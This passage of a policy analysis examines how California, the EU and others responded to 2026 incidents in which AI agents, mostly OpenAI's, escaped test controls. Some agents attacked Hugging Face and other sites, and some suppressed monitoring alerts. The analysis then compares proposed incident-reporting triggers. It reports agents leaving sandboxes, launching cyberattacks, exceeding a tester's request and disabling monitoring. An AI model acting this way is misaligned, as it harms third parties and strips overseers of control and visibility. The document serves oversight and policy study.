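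California's Office of Emergency Services said in August that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September. By then the investigation had widened to other incidents and risks involving the company's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta had also said that his office was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

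He was much less open in February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex. His office told Fortune (2026) that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. The state may have investigated privately, but a dispute over the wording of a safety framework attracted far less public attention than an attack on another company.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The cover page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither of them about AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The other is public nuisance law, which covers harm to a whole community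 or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues for this claim that the danger to everyone who relies on connected computers outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

SB 53 doesn't appear on the complaint's cover page or in its introduction, and news accounts describe only the two general claims. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can treat a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice, so it could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under that law. In the introduction, the state accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies, which resembles a breach of SB 53's rule that large developers must follow their published frameworks. The state would have a harder time claiming that OpenAI should have reported the intrusion, since another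 state agency had already said publicly that the reporting threshold wasn't met.

The general laws also give the state more useful remedies than SB 53, which provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation. In the lawsuit, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The penalties he requests are much smaller than SB 53's maximum, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but the total would depend on how the court counts violations. With two named defendants, 80 violations would bring $400,000 in penalties. If the court counted each customer who relied on a misleading statement as a violation, 100,000 customers would bring the total to $500 million.

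The state's central argument is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight in an environment with exploitable flaws. OpenAI's own account partly supports this: in May, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in OpenAI's published timeline, a security alert on its own network started the investigation on 19 July. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference would matter under any rule that counts the reporting deadline from when the developer discovers an incident.

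### The count of 80 incidents

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The state makes a slightly different claim in its complaint, where it alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to having lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Bonta's office also described the attack as one of at least 80 "cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

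An agent that reaches the internet without permission has escaped its developer's control, but it may not have attacked anyone. As IBTimes UK points out, OpenAI itself reported the 80 losses of control, and nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. OpenAI hasn't published a list, so outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

Even so, the figure is high compared with the 44 cases of agents misbehaving that METR had documented across several leading companies, some of which didn't involve an escape. OpenAI's admission suggests that public records contain only a fraction of the incidents developers know about. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report a loss of control only if it killed or injured somebody, and neither side has described any injury.

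OpenAI rejects most of the state's account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Detrow and Myrow, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, 2026). The state points to the June intrusion into an Australian government health portal as another serious case. In a longer reply to the Associated Press, Pusateri listed the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards (AP, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

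Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents, so Pusateri is right that the problem isn't unique to OpenAI, but that doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its precautions. In the lawsuit, Bonta cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If disclosures regularly become evidence against the companies that make them, other developers will have a reason to publish less.

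The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has told the state. In the complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling. The lawsuit could resolve this disagreement, because each side can demand evidence from the other before trial. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that this process might produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

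### Other responses in the United States

Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that aims to speed up California's oversight of AI and calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In 2024 he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. In September 2026 he also signed two laws on outside auditors and verifiers of AI. Auditors could find incidents that a developer missed or left out, but outside checks don't by themselves lower SB 53's threshold for reporting.

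The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law nationally, opened an investigation of the whole industry. Fifteen other states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the Hugging Face attack, which keeps the evidence available if they sue. Hacking is also a federal crime, but prosecutors would normally have to show that somebody intended it, and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack.

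In late September, senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House that commits their companies to "robust internal controls". The accord is voluntary, like the promises 16 companies made in Seoul in 2024, and CBS News mentions no penalty for breaking it.

That month the US also announced a dialogue with China on AI, including a channel for communicating about incidents. The channel could help if an AI agent from one country attacked systems in the other and the victim wrongly believed the attack was deliberate. Neither government appears to have published a threshold for using the channel, so officials will probably decide case by case when to use it.

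### What prompted each response

The responses fall into three groups: those that a reporting rule required, those that a company's report helped prompt, and those that came from discretion, publicity or general law. Several are hard to classify because the authorities haven't explained their reasons.

| Response | Legal power | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's report on the German wiki | Possibly Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act | Possibly a reporting rule, but OpenAI may have chosen to file |
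| The Commission's examination of that report | AI Act | The report |
| The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic | Article 91 of the AI Act | Partly the companies' private briefings and documents, partly the Office's discretion |
| The planned EU investigations | AI Act | Probably the same incidents and the answers to the Office's questions |
| California's investigation, subpoena and lawsuit | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | Publicity and general law |
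| The Federal Trade Commission's investigation and the other states' demands | General law, mainly consumer protection | Publicity |
| Newsom's order and the two September laws | Ordinary powers of the governor and legislature | Political discretion |
| The US accord and the channel with China | None that binds a company | Political discretion |

No response clearly belongs in the first group. The wiki report is the only candidate, and on the public facts it was probably voluntary.

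The EU's reporting duty under Article 55 may still have had some influence. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission before going public, perhaps because they knew enforcement would begin within days. California had a reporting law too, but state officials learned of the summer's incidents from public disclosures. The EU's broader definition, larger fines and direct supervision of developers could all explain the difference, but two companies in one summer are too few to show which of these mattered.

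Publicity prompts action less dependably than a reporting duty does. Publicity worked in July because Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it. The owner of a dormant wiki was much less likely to notice an attack, and the public didn't hear about that episode for several months. Reuters reported in *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* that AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers found them. On 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents and promised in it to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Two months later California was still suing the company for details of more than 80 losses of control.

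## Proposals since the incidents for triggers that are harder to avoid

By early December 2026, California had not changed the reporting rules in SB 53, and nobody appears to have introduced a bill to do so. OpenAI asked for an amendment on 21 August, in the last days of the legislative session. Governor Newsom's executive order told a state agency to recommend changes, including a definition of "critical safety incident" that would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, according to LawAI. Legislators can introduce bills again when the new session opens on 7 December. They can choose from several redesigns that each take a decision away from developers, though most also require somebody else to make a new decision.

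### LawAI's list of events

In July, Arnold and Llerena proposed that developers report whatever is most likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Their examples include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced skill in biology or hacking, and security failures. Developers would report before any harm occurred, and would include models they hadn't released. Arnold and Llerena accept such a broad trigger because the report would be short, and they would keep narrower triggers for more demanding disclosures.

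Under this test, the developer no longer decides whether the harm was bad enough, but it has to guess what would surprise other people. Engineers who have watched agents cheat for a year may not find another escape surprising, so a company could treat it as a known problem and not report it. The proposal works better as a goal for legislators than as a legal test.

LawAI, the legal research institute where Arnold works, later turned the idea into a list of reportable events. Its *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* would require a developer to report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model evading its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself, and any incident that damages or disrupts critical infrastructure. None of these requires an injury, and staff can check for most of them in the logs.

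The duty would also cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, however much computing went into training them. This could have mattered in July, because public information doesn't show whether the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was above SB 53's computing threshold. If it was below, the law may not have covered that model.

A developer could still avoid some reports by having fewer controls, since a model with open internet access has no barrier to get around. The developer could also avoid reports by not looking for incidents, so LawAI would require "reasonable" detection procedures. People could dispute what counts as reasonable, but a regulator could settle that before anyone is under pressure over a particular incident.

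LawAI would let California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) add new kinds of incident by regulation, which could be slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the US still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. It is safer to put the main list in the statute, as LawAI does, and use regulations only to extend it.

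In Europe, LawAI wants the AI Office to confirm in its guidelines that attacks by a model count as serious incidents. Read literally, the AI Act's term "property" seems to cover only physical damage, which would exclude the Hugging Face intrusion. The Commission's guidelines already include serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face intrusion but did not report the RubyGems incident in May, when its agents flooded a software registry with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Clearer guidelines would remove one excuse for not reporting such incidents without new legislation, but they don't bind the courts, which could still reject the Commission's reading.

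### OpenAI's amendment

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned that early-stage companies often couldn't afford to comply. It supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed the bill, according to The Next Web.

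A month after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI asked California to require "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". The proposed wording, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, defines these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development to stop models from bypassing a developer's internal security controls.

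The amendment would require developers to monitor their models before release, which is valuable because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. Because the wording includes "could", an incident can count before anything is stolen. But the definition requires both a bypass and a danger to a third party's confidential information. If agents took over the developer's own servers, that wouldn't count, although the proposed security protections are meant to prevent it. The monitoring duty also might not cover agents doing ordinary work inside the company, since they are not in training or evaluation. The published wording doesn't mention reports either. OpenAI presumably expects reports to follow from monitoring, but legislators would have to write that duty into the law.

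Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. This is a concern for a small company that trains a frontier model, but most start-ups never come near SB 53's computing threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to many policymakers. OpenAI's wording matters more than its motives. Its definition of an incident fits the attack it had already disclosed, but leaves takeovers of a developer's own network to the separate security protections.

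### Near misses and short first notices

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's rules require developers to report a near miss on its own, or to add up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Gomez and colleagues that identified both gaps. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

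If developers must report near misses, their obligation to report no longer depends on whether luck prevented harm, but they have to decide what could have happened. Suppose an agent writes a working attack on a hospital's server and a firewall blocks it. The company could call this a near miss or a safeguard working as intended. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between incidents and near misses as an open problem.

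LawAI would add near misses to its list, and any other incident the developer itself thinks is important for public safety, public health or national security. A regulator would have trouble proving what the developer thought, unless employees had made it obvious by expressing worry in messages to each other.

Another change would stop developers from waiting to report an incident until they understand it. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with containing an incident, the law could require only a simple notice, with a full report after the incident is over or when officials ask. The EU's template is already similar. As act legal explains, a company reports what it knows and records what is missing. Sidhu and colleagues describe doing this for dates by marking each one as known, estimated or unknown.

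Events like the Hugging Face intrusion seem to need a short reporting deadline, although Arnold and Llerena think it could be relaxed. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after its agents had gained administrator rights over an internal service. If OpenAI had been required to report this within 72 hours, California would have heard by 8 July, two days before the attack on Hugging Face began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. An early notice would have helped only if an official had read it quickly and asked whether the tests were still running.

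The developer could still delay the details by continuing to describe an incident as unresolved. The EU's Code of Practice sensibly limits this by requiring updates every four weeks.

### The incidents of 2026 under four rules

The table applies SB 53 and three of the proposals to the known incidents. The column for OpenAI's amendment assumes that developers would have to report what their monitoring found. The last column covers events that could have caused one of the harms in SB 53 but didn't. KQED reported two of the incidents: an early Claude Mythos model went further than a tester asked when escaping from a sandbox, and an unreleased OpenAI model escaped and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. The figure of 19 events for the UK AI Security Institute's tests comes from Schwab and colleagues.

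| Incident | SB 53 today | LawAI's list | OpenAI's amendment | Near misses of SB 53's harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Mythos model goes beyond a requested escape (April) | No: no injury | Probably: it went further than the tester asked | Unlikely: no known threat to outside data | Unlikely: no clear route to injury |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki (spring) | No: no injury | Probably: they took over an outside site | Unlikely: no confidential data known to be at risk | No: no clear route to injury |
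| OpenAI agents flood RubyGems (May) | No: no injury | Yes: some packages attacked users | Probably, if the agents were in training or evaluation | Arguable: malicious packages can spread widely |
| OpenAI models reach the internet (May and September) | No: no injury | Yes: they got round network controls | Arguable: a break-in could have followed | Arguable, for the same reason |
| OpenAI agents breach an Australian health portal (June) | No: no reported injury | Yes: a cyberattack | Probably, if the agents were in training or evaluation | Arguable: depends on whether they could have affected care |
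| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face (July) | Unlikely: only the deception category is in doubt | Yes: an escape and a cyberattack | Yes: they took private data | Arguable: depends on what the access allowed |
| OpenAI agents attack its own network (July) | Unlikely: no injury, and no deception shown | Yes: they got round controls | No: no third party | Arguable: depends on what they could reach |
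| Unreleased OpenAI model posts to GitHub (disclosed in July) | No: no injury | Yes: it left its sandbox | Unlikely: a post doesn't normally expose outside data | No: no clear route to injury |
| Anthropic's and Meta's models enter outside systems (disclosed in July and August) | No: no reported injury | Yes: even if the model is below the computing threshold | Probably, but not for Anthropic's non-frontier model | Depends on the systems |
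| 19 unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's tests | No: no reported injury | Perhaps, if the developer learned of an attack | Unclear: the wording doesn't say who must monitor | Depends on the action |
| OpenAI agents suppress monitoring alerts (disclosed in October) | Unclear: possibly deception, but the added risk is hard to prove | Yes: they got round controls | No: no third party | Arguable: depends on what they could have hidden |

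LawAI's list covers nearly every case because it specifies events regardless of their consequences. A near-miss duty tied to SB 53's existing harms would change much less than its supporters might hope, because the developer could dispute most of the cases.

### Letting an outsider classify

If an outsider classified incidents, the developer could no longer settle the arguable cases in its own favour. California has begun to prepare people who could do this. In June, two legislators described two linked bills in EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. One would create a commission to write voluntary safety standards, and the other a register of auditors who meet standards of ethics and financial independence. The two laws on auditors and verifiers that Newsom signed in September appear to come from these bills. As described in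 June, neither bill had auditors decide whether an incident was reportable.

The outsider would also have discretion, and might be lenient if the developer paid its fees and could replace it. The developer could also control what the outsider sees, as OpenAI did when it set the limits of the August investigation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial remedy in September. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes the plan, in which groups such as METR would have continuing access to a company's systems and training, much as employees do. These evaluators wouldn't have to wait for an invitation after something goes wrong.

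Access is of limited use to outsiders who have no authority to act on what they find. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every public evaluation body in the 20 jurisdictions they studied lacked this power. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar criticism of a proposed US framework, under which a federal agency would have to test each frontier model before release but couldn't block the release. The developer could also go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. For incidents, the simplest fix would be to have the outsider's decision start the reporting deadline, whether or not the company agreed.

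### Making the regulator respond

Any of these rules could produce a report that nobody acts on. LawAI proposes giving the OES power to demand records and testimony, order a developer to investigate particular questions, examine its systems with outside experts and publish the findings. Developers would have to keep the evidence for five years. But the office could still choose not to use these powers.

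Article 73 of the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring national authorities to take "appropriate measures" within seven days. If California combined that duty with LawAI's list, most of the incidents in the table would have required a response from the state as well as a report. The agency could no longer ignore a report, but it would decide which measures were appropriate, and might satisfy the rule just by sending a letter. To make that harder, the law could require a written decision to investigate, ask for more information or close the case, with reasons that legislators could check.

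An overworked agency would probably close most cases. In August the OES was still writing its procedures for serious reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing SB 53 by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, argues that early choices about how to sort incident information will shape California's approach for years, and concludes that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the guide's writers has since joined the OES, which should help, but the office would also need a budget to carry out a legal duty to respond.

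### What broader reporting would cost

The number of reports would rise sharply. OpenAI alone has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If five developers each reported 80 events a year and an official needed two days to process each report, the 400 reports would require about four full-time staff. If including near misses increased the number of reports tenfold, the agency would need about 36 staff, nearly as many as the 38 people the EU's AI Office gained in August. These estimates don't include the staff needed for investigations.

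The total also depends on how people count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a single incident begins and ends, and whether repeated failures count as one or many. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident or as 700, one for each agent. Letting developers group events with the same cause would save work, but a company could then put its worst event in a long list of minor ones. Sidhu and colleagues also describe an argument for accepting the extra work, that harms can look trivial one at a time but be severe in total.

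False alarms would add to the load. Suppose agents complete a million runs in a month and ten of them involve a real escape. A monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other runs will produce about 1,000 false alarms. The developer then has to sort the alerts before reporting anything, and so regains some of the discretion the rule was meant to remove. A false alarm is also much more disruptive if it stops work than if it produces a short notice. Triggers should therefore be broad for notices and narrower for pauses, or staff should have a short time to disprove an alert, as they do under OpenAI's 30-minute rule.

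Leaks are a more serious danger for these reports than for most. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, and a detailed report on such a flaw would help criminals until somebody fixed it. LawAI wants the state to share findings with other developers that might have the same weakness. This is sensible, but more people could then leak the findings. A short first notice could leave out the technical details, which could follow once a fix was ready.

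Reporting can also discourage testing, as Arnold and Llerena warned about SB 53's summaries of internal risk assessments. They recommend minimum standards for assessments, and reports that combine or anonymise results so that nobody suffers for finding a problem. LawAI also suggests shielding companies from penalties when they report incidents, as American aviation does for pilots. In a milder version, the AI Office would treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. Full protection would be hard to justify for a developer that caused serious harm through carelessness.

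These burdens seem manageable for LawAI's list, because the events on it are serious and the first report can be very short. The case for reporting every near miss is weaker until the agency has enough staff to read the reports.

### Slowing down together

Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause partly because a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. Better reporting doesn't solve that problem. On 3 September, five legislators behind the AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois tried to address it in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They called on all frontier developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They wanted developers to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for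 capabilities, and said the agreement wouldn't replace government action.

Many people in the industry share the worry about stopping alone. In July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement asking the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down by itself. *Coordinated Pausing* had already proposed that developers pause together when evaluations find dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

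A joint agreement would prevent a developer from continuing on the grounds that its rivals are. But the legislators leave the companies to negotiate the trigger, the speed limit and the choice of verifier, and there is no agreed way to measure whether safety has overtaken capability. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means in practice. A company could refuse to sign, or sign and move its fastest work into an area the agreement doesn't measure.

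Verification has to be quick as well as accurate. If a company can gain a two-month lead by cheating and the verifier needs three months to notice, the company benefits unless the penalty is large. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that checking AI development in data centres could be possible within a few years if governments and companies make a serious effort. One scheme would use special hardware in data centres and a shared facility that all sides trust. Until such a scheme exists, verifiers would depend mostly on evaluators inside the companies.

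The agreement might also violate antitrust law. Holland & Knight warns that American courts could treat it as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. Companies would therefore be wise to involve the federal government before signing, which makes an immediate agreement less likely.

On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined him the same day. The companies do not appear to have signed a joint agreement since. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and proposed that the law require all frontier companies to wait at least 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Anthropic will also delay the first stage of training its next model by at least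 six weeks.

A fixed wait is harder to avoid than a capability threshold because it doesn't depend on a test result. The developer would still decide whether a model was new or an update, and what counted as using that model to improve the next one, so a law would have to define both. Anthropic has accepted a wait for itself that is less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants the law to impose on everyone.
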